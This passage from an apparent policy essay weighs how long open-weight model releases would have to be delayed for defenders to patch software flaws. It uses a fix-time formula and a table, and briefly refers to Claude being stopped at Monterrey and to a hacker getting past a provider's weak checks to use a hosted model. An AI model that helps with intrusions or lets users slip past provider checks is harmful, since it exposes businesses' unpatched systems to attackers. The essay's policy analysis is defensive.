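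Old industrial equipment is even harder to update. A factory may have to stop production to update a controller, and the manufacturer may have stopped supplying updates long ago. If operators keep their machines for twenty years, delaying a model's release by four months will not give them time to replace the machines. But four months could be enough time to disconnect the machines from the office network or protect them with a password, which stopped Claude at Monterrey.

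### What a few months are worth

A delay protects a business from a particular flaw if defenders finish their work before attackers get a comparable model:

**time to find the flaw + time to write a fix + time to install it < length of the delay**

In the PHP2Shell case, the fix took 71 days from the August reports. If defenders had a capable hosted model, reported the flaw on the first day and needed the same 71 days to fix it, businesses would have roughly the amount of time in the table to install the fix.

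| Delay before attackers can download a similar model | Time left to install the fix |
|---|---|
| Two weeks, Z.ai's hold on GLM-5.3 | None |
| Three months | About 3 weeks |
| Four months | About 7 weeks |
| Seven months | About 20 weeks |

The last two rows are the two ends of the range AISI measured for the gap between hosted and open-weight models. Seven weeks is enough for a company that updates its servers every month, but not for a plant that shuts down for maintenance once a year. Most flaws would leave less time than the table suggests, because defenders would not find them all on the first day. Flaws that are easier to fix would leave more time. Attackers may also work out the flaw from the fix, even with a weaker model.

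The calculation assumes that attackers cannot use the hosted model while they wait. The hacker in Addis Ababa shows how easily that assumption can fail when a provider's checks are weak. The calculation also assumes that no other developer publishes a similar model first. The benefit of a delay ends when one does, so a delay helps most when the leading developers in both the US and China observe it.

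Delaying open release hurts defenders who cannot get the hosted version, such as a small company without the paperwork for a vetting scheme or an investigator in a country the provider does not serve. A developer can reduce this harm by giving verified defenders broad access during the delay, which is close to what Saxe recommends. If it gives access to only a few large companies, the delay protects far fewer businesses, and the complaint about concentrated power becomes much harder to answer.
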